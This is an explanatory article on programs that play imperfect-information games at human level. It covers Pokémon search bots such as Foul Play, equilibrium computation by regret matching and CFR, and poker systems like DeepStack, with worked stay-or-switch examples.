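# Human-level play in tactical games with hidden information: search, reinforcement learning and language-model agents

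## The games, what they hide, and why a good player must mix moves

In many strategy games, players act without seeing everything that affects the outcome. A poker player does not see the opponent's cards. In the board game Stratego, a player sees where the opponent's pieces stand, but not which of them is the Marshal and which is a Bomb. Game theorists call these games of imperfect information, and call chess and Go games of perfect information because both players see the complete position. Over the past decade, researchers have built programs that play several games of imperfect information at or near the level of strong humans, including poker, Stratego and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

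Competitive Pokémon battling belongs to the same family, and players must also build their teams before they meet. They choose from a very large set of options and then have to play whatever matchup results. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a test suite for Pokémon programs, treats building a team and playing it as two tightly coupled problems.

### A Pokémon battle

Pokémon began as a series of role-playing video games about collecting creatures and making them fight. The competitive game keeps only the fights. *An Intro to Pokémon AI for Researchers*, a guide for newcomers to the PokéAgent Challenge research competition, explains that each player brings a team of six creatures. For each one, the player has chosen a species, four moves, a held item, an ability (a standing special property) and statistics such as speed, attack and defence. In one-against-one battles, each side has one creature on the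 field and five in reserve. Every turn, a player either uses one of the active creature's four moves or swaps it for a reserve, which makes about nine options. Moves take away hit points, a creature with none left faints, and the last player with a creature standing wins.

Many of the tactics depend on types. A Water attack does heavy damage to a Fire creature and little to a Grass one, so a player whose Fire creature faces a Water creature will often want to switch to a Grass creature. Both players choose their actions before either takes effect. Switches happen first, followed by attacks in order of priority and speed, so if one player switches, the other's attack hits the new creature. An attacker who expected the switch may have picked a move that hurts that creature.

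Most Pokémon programs that have played humans have done so on Pokémon Showdown, a free online simulator. Showdown ranks players by Elo, a rating it updates after each game, and by GXE, its estimate of the chance of beating a randomly drawn player. Both measures have faults. Each format has its own ladder, and three formats matter here. In OU ("OverUsed"), players build their own teams and have one creature each on the field at a time. In random battles, the simulator generates the teams. VGC is the format of the Video Game Championships, the official tournaments that the Pokémon Company launched in 2008, and each player has two creatures on the field at a time.

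VGC players show each other all six team members, then secretly choose four to bring. Official events moved to a new game, Pokémon Champions, during May 2026. According to Victory Road's *Pokémon Champions*, a rules guide from an organiser of community tournaments, each player has 45 seconds per move and seven minutes in total, and the game ends after 20 minutes. A program must do any calculation before its moves within those limits.

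### Four sources of uncertainty

The opponent's team is the largest unknown, and how much of it is visible depends on the format. In the four oldest generations of OU, a player starts with no information about the other team. From the fifth generation on, Showdown reveals the six species before the battle begins, but moves, items, abilities and statistics become known only when they affect play. In VGC, closed team sheets hide everything except the species. Official tournaments use open team sheets, which hide only the statistics from the opponent under the previous game's text of The Pokémon Company's *Video Game Rules, Formats, & Penalty Guidelines*. The Champions lists also show each creature's "stat alignment", which gives a partial clue to its statistics. The hidden statistics still matter, because a few points of speed can decide who moves first and a few points of defence can decide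 whether an attack knocks out its target.

Players infer the missing information. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) give examples in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*. A player might know that one species often accompanies another, or that a species commonly carries either of two moves but rarely both. The opponent knows this too, and may reveal details that suggest one team design so that a different one comes as a surprise later.

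The opponent's choice on the current turn is also hidden, because both players commit at the same moment. A move may therefore be a winning one if the opponent switches and a blunder if the opponent stays. Grigsby and colleagues call accurate prediction of these choices the key skill that separates high-level players from the rest. The problem is more acute in VGC because of moves such as Protect, which blocks any attack on its user but wastes a turn if the attack goes elsewhere.

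Chance affects almost every action. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) explains that in VGC even a basic attack has its damage scaled by one of 16 equally likely multipliers, and it can miss, land a critical hit or set off a side effect. Up to four creatures attack in one VGC turn, and Yu estimates that a single pair of choices can have between a hundred and a thousand possible results. With this much luck, the better player doesn't always win. *PokéAgent Challenge* reports that the best humans have only a 75–90% chance of beating a random opponent, depending on the format.

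In VGC, players also don't know which four of the opponent's six creatures are in the battle. There are 15 possible selections. Once the opponent's opening pair is on the field, six possibilities remain for the other two, and when a third creature appears, only three remain for the last. Yu reports that in matches over several games, human opponents learn which creatures a program tends to select before they learn anything else about it.

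The opponent has already chosen their team and selection of four, so their behaviour gives evidence about both. Nobody knows the damage roll in advance, so a player can only weigh its odds. The opponent's choice on the current turn is the hardest to pin down, because the opponent is trying to predict the player at the same time.

### What Stratego and poker hide

Stratego has no dice or cards. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of 12 types on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board. Players then take turns moving one piece, usually by one square. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see both types, and the lower-ranked piece leaves the board, or both leave if their ranks are equal. However, Miners can capture Bombs, and the weak Spy defeats the Marshal, the highest rank, if the Spy attacks. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or leaving the opponent without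 a legal move. The only hidden information is the types of the pieces that have not yet fought, but there is a lot of it. Moving a piece reveals some of it, because Bombs and Flags cannot move and only a Scout can cross several squares at once. Attacking reveals more, since a player who uses the second-highest rank to capture a minor piece shows the opponent where their second-highest piece is.

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the poker variant that researchers have studied most, hides much less. Each player receives two private cards, which are the only information one player has and the other lacks. Neither player knows the order of the deck. Five public cards follow in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold and give up the pot, call the opponent's bet, or raise by almost any amount up to the remaining chips. If nobody folds,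 the better five-card hand wins. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) uses the format of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips and the larger of the two forced opening bets is 100.

| Game | Hidden from one player | Actions per turn | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | 1,225 possible opposing hands | fold, call, or up to 20,000 bet sizes | at most 4 betting rounds |
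| Stratego | about 1.4 × 10³³ opposing setups | fewer than 250 legal moves | often hundreds of moves |
| OU, ninth generation | roughly 10²⁸ versions of the six visible species | about 9 | 20–100 turns |
| VGC, open team sheets | 15 selections of four, and about 10⁷ stat allocations per creature | about 100 per player, 10,000 in combination | 5–20 turns |

*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts 1,326 two-card hands, of which 1,225 remain possible for the opponent once a player has looked at their own. The Stratego entry follows from the piece list and agrees with the "over 10³³" in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives a larger number, 10⁶⁶, which matches the number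 of possible setups for both players together. The same paper gives 3,600 possible actions at every step, but a player's 33 movable pieces could never have more than 244 legal moves in total, even on an empty board.

For Pokémon, the count depends heavily on which options are included. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, estimate 10²¹⁵ legal ninth-generation teams. This is a loose upper bound because it gives every species the 375-move repertoire of the most versatile one. Counting only the options that reasonably skilled players select at least 1% of the time reduces the total to about 10³⁸. Excluding the choice of species, which the preview reveals, leaves the 10²⁸ in the table.

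A game's total size is a poor guide to how hard its hidden part is. In 2010 the poker competition multiplied all its stakes by fifty, which kept the ratios between them the same but gave players up to 20,000 bet sizes instead of 400. By Johanson's count, the number of decision points rose from about 10⁴⁸ to more than 10¹⁶¹, while the cards a player could hold stayed the same. For programs that reason explicitly about every possible hidden state, the number of those states matters most. Sokota and colleagues point out that the most successful poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which is why they can handle poker's 1,326 possible hands but not Stratego.

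### One turn in full: stay or switch

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The probabilities are there for a reason, and a single turn shows it. Suppose the attacker has a Water creature in play and the defender a Fire creature, with a Grass creature in reserve. The attacker can strike the active creature with a Water move, or aim at the expected replacement with an Ice move, which is strong against Grass and weak against Fire. The defender can stay or switch. Suppose also that the attacker's chances of winning the whole battle, after each combination, are these:

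| | Defender stays | Defender switches |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes the active creature | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Attacker aims at the replacement | 0.3 | 0.7 |

For any pair of moves, one player would do better by changing. If the attacker strikes, the defender prefers to switch. If the defender switches, the attacker prefers to aim at the replacement, and then the defender would rather have stayed.

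Let the attacker strike with probability *p*. The attacker's winning chance is then

- 0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p* if the defender stays,
- 0.4*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 − 0.3*p* if the defender switches.

A defender who knows *p* will choose the response that gives the attacker the lower chance of winning, so the attacker wants to make that lower chance as high as possible. The attacker's chance rises with *p* against a stay and falls with *p* against a switch, so the best *p* is where the two chances are equal. Solving 0.3 + 0.5*p* = 0.7 − 0.3*p* gives *p* = 0.5 and a winning chance of 0.55.

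We can find the defender's best mix the same way. If the defender stays with probability *q*, striking gives the attacker a chance of 0.4 + 0.4*q*, and aiming at the replacement gives 0.7 − 0.4*q*. These are equal at *q* = 0.375, where the attacker's chance is again 0.55. So the attacker strikes half the time, the defender stays 37.5% of the time, and neither can do better by changing alone. A pair of policies like this is called a Nash equilibrium.

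An opponent can exploit predictable play. If the attacker always strikes, the defender can always switch, which lowers the attacker's chance of winning from the equilibrium value of 0.55 to 0.40. If the attacker always aims at the replacement, the defender can lower it to 0.30. A defender who always stays raises the attacker's chance to 0.80, and one who always switches raises it to 0.70. A policy's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to the equilibrium value, against an opponent who replies as well as possible. It is 0.15 for the attacker who always strikes and 0.25 for the one who always aims at the replacement. Small errors lower the chance of winning only slightly. An attacker who strikes 60% of the time still has at least a 0.52 chance.

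Equilibrium play can be counterintuitive. If the attacker's chance in the top left cell rises from 0.8 to 0.9, striking a creature that stays becomes more rewarding, but the equilibrium attacker strikes less often, about 44% of the time. This is because the defender has more reason to leave and stays only a third of the time. The attacker's overall chance still rises, to about 0.57.

Equilibrium play also doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent. Against a defender who always stays, an attacker who strikes half the time wins 0.55, but one who strikes every time would win 0.80. Moravčík and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors, where an exact equilibrium player only ties, on average, with someone who almost always plays rock.

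So far the attacker has known that the defender holds the Grass creature, but usually the attacker has only a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden information. Suppose the attacker thinks there is an 80% chance that the defender holds the Grass creature, and that a defender without it has nothing useful to switch to and always stays. The attacker should still strike half the time. A defender who holds the Grass creature now stays only about 22% of the time, because defenders without it already account for more than half of the staying that the equilibrium requires. If the belief drops below 62.5%, the attacker should strike every time. Imperfect information therefore calls for randomness in many positions, but not all.

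In the same example, beliefs and policies depend on each other. If the attacker sees the defender stay, Bayes' rule lowers the attacker's belief that the defender holds the Grass creature from 80% to about 47%, but only because defenders who hold it rarely stay. If they always stayed, the belief would remain at 80%. Perfect-information games with alternating turns don't have this circular dependence, so a player can simply choose the move that leads to the best position.

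### Five ways to build a player

In a real battle, a program isn't given the four winning chances, so it must estimate them or do without them. It can search, which means looking ahead from the current position before each move. It can also rely on what it learned beforehand, for example through self-play, in which a program improves by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. Builders have combined search and prior learning in five main ways, which overlap a good deal.

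Search over guessed worlds fills in the opponent's hidden details with a guess, looks ahead as if the guess were true, and averages the results over several guesses. Equilibrium search, the method of DeepStack in poker and PokaiTrainer in VGC, keeps a probability distribution over the hidden details and computes a nearly unexploitable mix of moves for the position at hand. It usually does this with counterfactual regret minimization, an iterative procedure that shifts play towards actions that would have done better in earlier iterations. Self-play learning, which Perolat and colleagues used for their Stratego program DeepNash, trains a network in advance by having it play against itself, and the trained network then chooses moves during the game. Learning from human records starts from battles that people have played. Grigsby and colleagues reconstructed more than 475,000 of them from Showdown's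 archive to train their Pokémon policies. Language-model agents give a general-purpose model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini a text description of the battle and let it choose the move, often with search or other tools in the surrounding software.

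## Search over guessed worlds with expert knowledge built in

The rules of Pokémon are public and exact, so a program can use a simulator to compute every possible result of an attack instead of learning the results from experience. Sarantinos (2022), in *Teamwork Under Extreme Uncertainty*, counts over 800 species, 700 moves and 250 abilities in the seventh generation, and argues that a neural network would have to infer these mechanics from battles whose teams almost never repeat. Yu adds that knowledge of particular interactions takes up network capacity that could be used for strategy, whereas search can work them out as they arise. Many early builders therefore relied on a simulator, a handwritten description of what makes a position good, and lookahead.

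### From Technical Machine to the MIT agent

Around 2010, a member of Smogon, the main forum for competitive players, began building a program called Technical Machine. In the forum thread *Technical Machine*, obi described its method, expectiminimax, as a game between the program, its opponent and chance. The search takes the highest-scoring option when the program moves, the lowest-scoring when the opponent moves, and a probability-weighted average at chance events. For example, an attack with a 6.25% chance of a critical hit is worth 225 if a critical hit leads to a position worth 600 and an ordinary hit to one worth 200.

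The search can't reach the end of the battle, so a handwritten formula, the evaluation function, scores the positions where it stops. In obi's plan, the formula counted surviving creatures, their hit points, conditions such as paralysis, and traps that hurt creatures as they switch in. It had to be simple because the search would call it thousands of times a turn. According to obi, a formula that found the best move 5% more often but took twice as long would usually weaken the program. Chance already made the search slow. One use of the move Fire Fang has 128 possible results, and a turn between two lone creatures, each with four attacks that each have one side effect, has 65,536.

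In later posts in the thread, obi proposed that the program assume the opponent's most likely hidden team. If the opponent opened with Heatran, the program would fill in Heatran's five most common teammates and its most common moves and item, then revise the guess as the battle went on. This is the simplest form of determinization, in which the search treats a single guess as true.

Expectiminimax also treats simultaneous choices as if one player moved first. In the stay-or-switch example, the program would assume that the defender sees the attacker's choice before answering it. Striking would then be worth 0.4 and aiming at the replacement 0.3, so the program would always strike. A defender who noticed could exploit this by always switching. Another forum member raised the same problem. obi had already called a Nash equilibrium mix the ideal but had put off adding it, and Technical Machine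 still lacked it on reaching Showdown.

By then, obi judged in *All Gens Technical Machine update* that the program was about as strong as a mediocre player when it looked two turns ahead and much stronger when it looked three ahead. It lost a best-of-three match of random battles 2–1 to a bot by Patrick Mariglia, which also used expectiminimax at the time. *Nash equilibrium estimation in competitive Pokémon using search and supervised learning*, a bachelor's thesis, proposed a way to find the kind of mixed strategy that obi had put off calculating. The method uses search and a neural network that evaluates positions to fill in a table of payoffs for the current turn, then calculates an equilibrium from the table.

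University researchers had also begun comparing bots. *Showdown AI competition* (Lee and Togelius, 2017) proposed a contest for programs on a clone of the game. *Optimal Battle Strategy in Pokémon using Reinforcement Learning* (Kalose, Kaya and Kim, 2018) used Q-learning instead of search, so its agent learned the value of each action from experience. The best version tried actions more often when it estimated their value to be higher. The paper evaluated the agent partly by its win rate against an opponent that moved at random, which gives little idea of how it would have done against people. A separate Stanford student project used expectiminimax with an evaluation function learned from play. Sarantinos took that project as evidence that a handwritten evaluation function is a poor choice.

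The often-repeated claim that an AI ranked 33rd in the world at Pokémon refers to Sarantinos's own program, Athena2020. The ranking comes from Showdown's ladder for seventh-generation random battles, where Athena2020 played 643 battles over three days in August 2020. It entered the top 500 after 79 battles and peaked at 33rd after 227. After first entering the top 500, it was ranked there two-thirds of the time. The eighth generation was already out, and most players move to the newest games, although Sarantinos argues that enough devoted players remain to keep the top of an older ladder difficult.

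Athena2020 looked two turns ahead. It scored the final positions by matching each of its creatures against each opposing creature in a short one-on-one fight, then averaging the results. A learning algorithm predicted the opponent's choice from the payoffs and the opponent's earlier moves, and the program played its best reply. For hidden details, it used the single most probable value. To stand in for species it hadn't seen, it chose a group that did about as well against its own team as the average of all 802 species would. On the first turn of lookahead, it limited chance to a fixed set of random numbers per side, and after that it assumed average luck. Experiments suggested that each set should hold between 8 and 20 numbers. Even with these simplifications, the program needed four 48-core servers to move in time.

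Sarantinos deliberately kept the search short, arguing that each extra turn adds another guess about the opponent, the hidden details and chance events, until the program is planning for a battle that won't happen. Technical Machine's improvement when it searched three turns ahead instead of two is evidence against this, as is the success of later programs that search much deeper.

In the MIT master's thesis *Winning at Pokémon Random Battles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2024) kept the search but replaced the handwritten knowledge with a neural network that learned through self-play to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. The network guided a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play more than others. The agent peaked at rank 8 in fourth-generation random battles, with an Elo of 1693, the best known result for a program in that format at the time. Grigsby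 and colleagues named Wang's agent and Mariglia's heuristic search as the best Pokémon programs before their own.

### How Foul Play chooses a move

Mariglia's bot, now called Foul Play, plays one-on-one formats and is the most developed example of determinized search in Pokémon. Mariglia (2025) considers predicting the opponent's sets at least as important as searching well. A set is the moves, item, ability and statistics that a player has given one creature.

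For each opposing creature, the program starts with a long list of possible sets and removes those that the battle rules out. When an attack lands, it compares the simulated damage with the actual damage to narrow down the opponent's statistics. If two moves have equal priority, their order puts a limit on the opponent's speed. Battle events also reveal some items. If weather lasts more than five turns, the creature that set it holds the item that extends it. A creature that takes damage from traps as it enters isn't wearing Heavy-Duty Boots, which would have protected it.

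Foul Play then generates several complete battles by guessing whatever is still unknown. It picks more likely details more often, based on Smogon's usage statistics, teams posted on forums, and public replays. In random battles, it draws unseen creatures from the pool that Showdown's generator uses. In third-generation OU, which has no team preview, it picks common species without reasoning about how people build teams. Mariglia, in the forum thread *(Re-)Introducing Foul Play*, calls this step "very non-scientific" and suspects, without data, that sampling more than about eight battles adds little.

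Foul Play runs a separate Monte Carlo tree search for each sampled battle. Each pass starts at the current position, follows choices for both players down the tree until it reaches a new position, scores that position, and adds the score to the averages for every choice along the way. Foul Play repeats this for several seconds and then combines the results from all the sampled battles. It usually searches promising lines ten or more turns deep and poor ones only two or three. The older expectiminimax version examined every line equally and rarely got past five turns.

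During a pass, both players choose at the same time, and each uses a separate upper-confidence rule. For each of their own actions, a player computes

average result + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of passes through the position, *n* is the number in which the player chose that action, and *c* sets how strongly the rule favours neglected actions. The player picks the action with the highest total. Suppose that, in the stay-or-switch example, the attacker has struck in 60 of 100 passes and won 0.56 on average, and has aimed at the replacement in 40 and won 0.54. With *c* = 1, the totals are about 0.84 and 0.88, so the attacker aims at the replacement next. The defender does the same with "stay" and "switch", without seeing the attacker's choice. This removes expectiminimax's assumption that the opponent moves second. *Stockfish for RBY*, a forum post introducing Oak, a toolkit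 for training first-generation Pokémon networks, objects that such rules often play well but don't produce strategies of low exploitability, however long the search runs.

Counting critical hits, one attack can do up to 32 different amounts of damage, and following each one would make the search tree too large. What matters most is usually whether the target faints, so Foul Play groups the rolls by that outcome and averages the damage within each group. In Mariglia's example, the move Shadow Ball hits a creature with 191 hit points left. Twelve of the 16 rolls knock it out, and the others do 184, 186, 188 or 190 damage. Foul Play creates one branch for the knockout, with a probability of 75%, and treats the other four rolls as 187 damage. Shadow Ball also has a 20% chance of lowering the target's special defence, which matters only if the target survives, so Foul Play splits the remaining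 25% into a 20% branch without that effect and a 5% branch with it.

The search also saves time by not copying positions. Foul Play's engine, written in the fast programming language Rust, lists the changes a turn makes, applies them, and reverses them when the search backs up. Mariglia reports that four cores of a recent mid-range processor and 16 gigabytes of memory are enough.

The scores at the ends of the lines come from a handwritten evaluation function. Mariglia set its values by trial and error, tested changes by playing each new version against the last, and tried promising versions on the ladder. The function misses interactions its author hasn't thought of. One user watched the program keep raising a creature's attack against a Dondozo, whose Unaware ability ignores such boosts, and traced the mistake to the evaluation function. The program is also better with attacking teams than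 defensive ones, because a slow plan may take more than ten turns to work and the function relies on clear gains in hit points before then.

A neural network might judge positions better, but it takes longer to run. Mariglia knows of one attempt to put a network in the engine, and it slowed the search so much that the program played much worse. Oak's small networks may avoid that problem. In tests by Oak's developer, even Monte Carlo evaluation, which estimates a position by playing it out, beat Foul Play's formula. A network trained on three-against-three battles then beat Monte Carlo evaluation 95–5 in full battles. Those tests used only first-generation rules, but they suggest that the handwritten formula is a weak part of Foul Play's design.

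### Ladder ratings

Mariglia measured Foul Play's GXE only after its rating had settled. Peak Elo and rank depend more on luck, and Mariglia attributes Foul Play's fourth place in third-generation OU to a lucky run.

| Format | GXE | Peak Elo | Best rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| OU, ninth generation | 80% | 1879 | top 100 |
| OU, fifth generation | 76% | about 1600 | top 200 |
| OU, third generation | 71% | 1815 | 4 |
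| Random battles, ninth generation | 88% | 2341 | top 50 |
| Random battles, fourth generation | 85% | 1728 | 3 |
| Random battles, first generation | 75% | about 1450 | top 500 |
| Battle Factory, ninth generation | 81% | 1624 | 1 |

A later summary by Karten and colleagues gives a figure above 90% for ninth-generation random battles. Several of these ratings fall within the 75–90% range for the best humans. Foul Play later won the ninth-generation OU tournament at the 2025 PokéAgent Challenge.

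Mariglia says the differences between formats depend on how accurate the engine is and how well the program can guess what it can't see. In random battles a creature often has fewer than a dozen possible sets, so the format is close to playing with open team sheets. The ratings mostly fit this explanation. The first-generation result may reflect the engine, which Mariglia has checked less thoroughly for the oldest games. Battle Factory, in which Showdown deals out teams of standard sets, ranks first, but its GXE is only a point above that of ninth-generation OU, so it supports the explanation less than its rank suggests. Each GXE also depends on who plays that ladder, so small differences between formats mean little.

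### When every guessed world has a different answer

Averaging over guesses has a flaw that more guesses and deeper search don't fix. Suppose the opponent's last creature has one of two equally likely sets, one built to withstand physical attacks and the other special attacks. The player can attack now with a move that wins with probability 0.7 against either set, or spend a turn strengthening both kinds of attack and then choose one. The right choice always wins and the wrong one always loses.

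| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average found by the search | Real chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wait, then choose | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In each guessed world, the set is filled in, so the search finds the right follow-up and scores waiting at 1.0. In the real battle, the player still doesn't know the set when choosing the follow-up and has to use the same one against both, so waiting wins half the time. The determinized program waits anyway, which lowers its chance of winning by 0.2. Researchers call this error strategy fusion, because the search combines a different plan for each set, which a player who doesn't know the set can't do.

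The same assumption distorts how the program treats information. In a guessed world, the simulated opponent can also see the program's whole team, so the search finds no advantage in concealing an item or bluffing about a set. The value the program gives to scouting depends on how it combines its searches. Suppose there are two guessed worlds, and a scouting move scores 0.9 in both because it reveals the set in time, while each immediate commitment scores 1.0 in one world and 0 in the other. Averaging the scores would favour scouting. But if the program counts how often each search chose each move, scouting may get almost no votes, because a commitment scores higher in each world.

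*Stockfish for RBY* argues that determinization is the simplest and most reliably effective way to deal with hidden information. In its view, builders can treat predicting the opponent's team and searching a game with nothing hidden as independent problems and improve each separately. The post considers CFR infeasible for a game as large as first-generation OU, and its extensions to large games enormously complex and computationally demanding. Yu has since adapted one of those extensions to VGC with open team sheets, but leaves closed sheets, where the program must infer whole sets, to future work. Foul Play's ratings are the best evidence for the post's position, since they show that a program can ignore strategy fusion and still beat most people.

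In the example, if the program puts probability *b* on the first set, waiting actually wins with probability *b* or 1 − *b*, whichever is larger. Waiting is therefore the right choice when *b* is above 0.7 or below 0.3, and the determinized program makes a mistake only between those values. Inference helps when the evidence points to one set, but even a perfectly accurate belief of 50–50 leaves the error as large as before. The two problems are independent only when the program is nearly certain or the same plan works in every likely world.

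If the opponent's action reveals the set with probability *r* during the waiting turn, waiting wins with probability 0.5 + 0.5*r* in the 50–50 case, which is better than attacking now when *r* is above 0.4. Pokémon battles reveal a lot in a few turns, since every move, item effect and damage number is evidence, so many plans that depend on knowing the set are sound. Strategy fusion should do the most harm when two common sets call for opposite answers and the player must commit before learning which one the opponent has.

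By this reasoning, random battles should suit Foul Play, and the oldest OU formats, which have no team preview, should be harder for it. At the 2025 competition it qualified first in ninth-generation OU but eighth in first-generation OU, where, according to Karten and colleagues, more information is effectively hidden. These results fit the reasoning, but the lower rank could also be due to the less accurate first-generation engine or to rival programs trained by reinforcement learning, which were especially strong in that format.

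## Equilibrium search from poker to general games

Determinization fails when it searches as if both players could see everything. Poker researchers instead kept the cards hidden in the calculation and computed an approximate Nash equilibrium of the whole game.

The main argument for this approach is that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to any opponent, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players swap sides. This holds even if the opponent knows the strategy, so the program doesn't need to work out how its opponent plays. Brown and Sandholm (2019) also argue in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* that known methods of finding and exploiting an opponent's weaknesses need too many games to be competitive against people, and that a program that leaves the equilibrium to exploit someone usually becomes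 exploitable itself. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, opponents who make mistakes at poker lose to an equilibrium player, and even tying against one is difficult.

### Regret matching, round by round

Most of these programs find their equilibrium by playing against themselves and keeping count of regret. If *v*ₜ(*a*) is what action *a* would have earned in round *t*, and πₜ(*a*) is the probability the player gave it, the regret for that action is

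*r*ₜ(*a*) = *v*ₜ(*a*) − Σ_b πₜ(*b*) *v*ₜ(*b*),

the amount by which it would have beaten the player's actual mix. The player adds up each action's regrets over all rounds so far to get a total, *R*ₜ(*a*). Regret matching then sets the next mix in proportion to the positive totals:

πₜ₊₁(*a*) = max(*R*ₜ(*a*), 0) / Σ_b max(*R*ₜ(*b*), 0).

If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

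In the stay-or-switch turn, the equilibrium attacker strikes half the time and the equilibrium defender stays 37.5% of the time. Suppose both players begin with 50–50 mixes and update in turn, the attacker first. Against a defender who stays half the time, striking gives the attacker 0.6, aiming at the replacement gives 0.5, and the attacker's mix gives 0.55. The regrets are +0.05 for striking and −0.05 for aiming, so the attacker now always strikes. Against an attacker who always strikes, staying gives the attacker 0.8, switching gives 0.4, and the defender's mix gives 0.6. The defender wants to minimize the attacker's value, so the regrets are −0.2 for staying and +0.2 for switching, and the defender now always switches.

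In the second round, striking wins 0.4 and aiming wins 0.7. The attacker's total regret for aiming rises to 0.25 while the total for striking remains 0.05, so the attacker strikes with probability 0.05/0.30, or one time in six. The defender, who has been switching every time, would have done 0.267 better by staying. That brings the defender's total regrets to 0.067 for staying and 0.2 for switching, so the defender stays a quarter of the time.

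| Round | Attacker strikes | Average so far | Defender stays | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | 0% | 39% | 79% | 35% |
| 4 | 53% | 42% | 76% | 45% |
| 8 | 50% | 59% | 0% | 31% |
| 12 | 33% | 48% | 64% | 36% |
| Equilibrium | | 50% | | 37.5% |

The current mixes keep swinging as each player responds to the other, but the average mixes approach the equilibrium. An attacker who played the average of the first 12 rounds would win at least 0.538 against any defender, 0.012 below the equilibrium value. After one round, the average is to always strike, which guarantees only 0.40.

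### From one turn to a game of poker

In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues extended this idea to games with many decisions in a row. Their method, CFR, keeps a separate table of regrets for each situation a player can tell apart, such as a particular hand after a particular series of bets. The value of each action is counterfactual, meaning that it accounts for how likely the opponent and the deal are to produce the situation but assumes that the player was trying to reach it. After each simulated hand, the program calculates how much better or worse every alternative to its decisions would have done. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound on the average strategy's error relative to equilibrium. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* iterations, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

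In 2015, researchers used CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and just under 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit hold'em is far too large to solve this way, so for years developers ran CFR on a smaller version of the game that treated similar hands, and similar bet sizes, as identical.

Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced opening bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and professionals consider winning 50 a sizeable margin. In 2015 Claudico, a program built on a simplified version of the game, lost to a team of professionals by 91. Its successors beat other programs but still had severe weaknesses. Moravčík and colleagues report that local best response, a simple search for good replies, could win more than 3,000 per hand from each of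 four such programs, including top entries from the 2016 competition. That is more than four times what the programs would have lost by folding every hand.

### Why a position cannot be solved alone

Chess programs avoid solving the whole game by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions where they stop. This method breaks down when information is hidden. For example, a search could model the stay-or-switch turn as the attacker choosing first, in secret, and stop there. Both attacks win 0.55 at equilibrium, so the search would assign 0.55 to each branch and treat any mix as equally good, including always striking, which a defender can exploit. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows the same failure in a version of rock-paper-scissors where games involving scissors count double.

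The value of each action here depends on *p*, the probability that the attacker strikes. A search needs a separate value for each action the attacker might secretly have chosen, and it must update those values as *p* changes. If *p* is 0.6, the defender always switches, so striking is worth 0.4 and aiming at the replacement is worth 0.7, and the search should move towards aiming. If *p* is 0.4, the defender always stays, so striking is worth 0.8 and aiming at the replacement is worth 0.3, and the search should move back towards striking.

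In poker, the hidden information is each player's hand. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold to every bet, so the right way to play that hand depends on how the player would act with every other hand. Brown and colleagues explain how to handle this dependence by imagining a game with a referee. Each player is dealt one of 52 cards but can't see it. On their turn, players announce the probability that they would fold, call or raise with each card they could hold, and the referee, who can see the card, picks an action using the probabilities for that card. Everyone then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the player holds each card. The players no longer have any private information, yet the game is strategically identical to the original, as long as both players' strategies are common knowledge.

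A position in the referee's game is a public belief state, made up of the public history and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Unlike the ordinary position, it has a single well-defined value. A program can therefore search a few moves ahead and let a value network estimate the rest, provided that the network receives both players' beliefs and returns a value for each private hand. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that a network given only the public history evaluates a position with no well-defined value, while one given the private card evaluates something the opponent can't condition on.

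### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues built at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, calculates a new strategy every time it has to act and then throws it away. To do this safely, it keeps track of the probability that it would have reached this point with each possible hand, and the value the opponent could expect from each of their possible hands under the previous solution. The new strategy must not let the opponent do better than that with any hand, so recalculating doesn't create a weakness that an opponent could steer towards. DeepStack never estimates which hands this particular opponent is likely to hold.

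The program uses CFR to solve each position, looking at most four actions ahead. A neural network estimates the values beyond that point, and the program must query it on every CFR iteration because the players' mixed strategies keep changing. The builders trained the network for positions after the fourth public card on 10 million randomly generated situations that they had already solved. Limiting each player to folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything reduced a typical search to about 10⁷ decision points. A single graphics card could solve a search of that size in under five seconds, although limiting the bets removed the theoretical guarantee.

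The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack online in November and December 2016. The organisers asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks and offered prizes of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. The players completed 44,852 hands, and DeepStack won by 492 per hand, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. Only 11 players finished all 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat those 11 by an estimated 394 per hand, and its win was statistically significant against ten of them. Local best response, which had beaten the earlier programs heavily, lost to DeepStack by more than 350 per hand.

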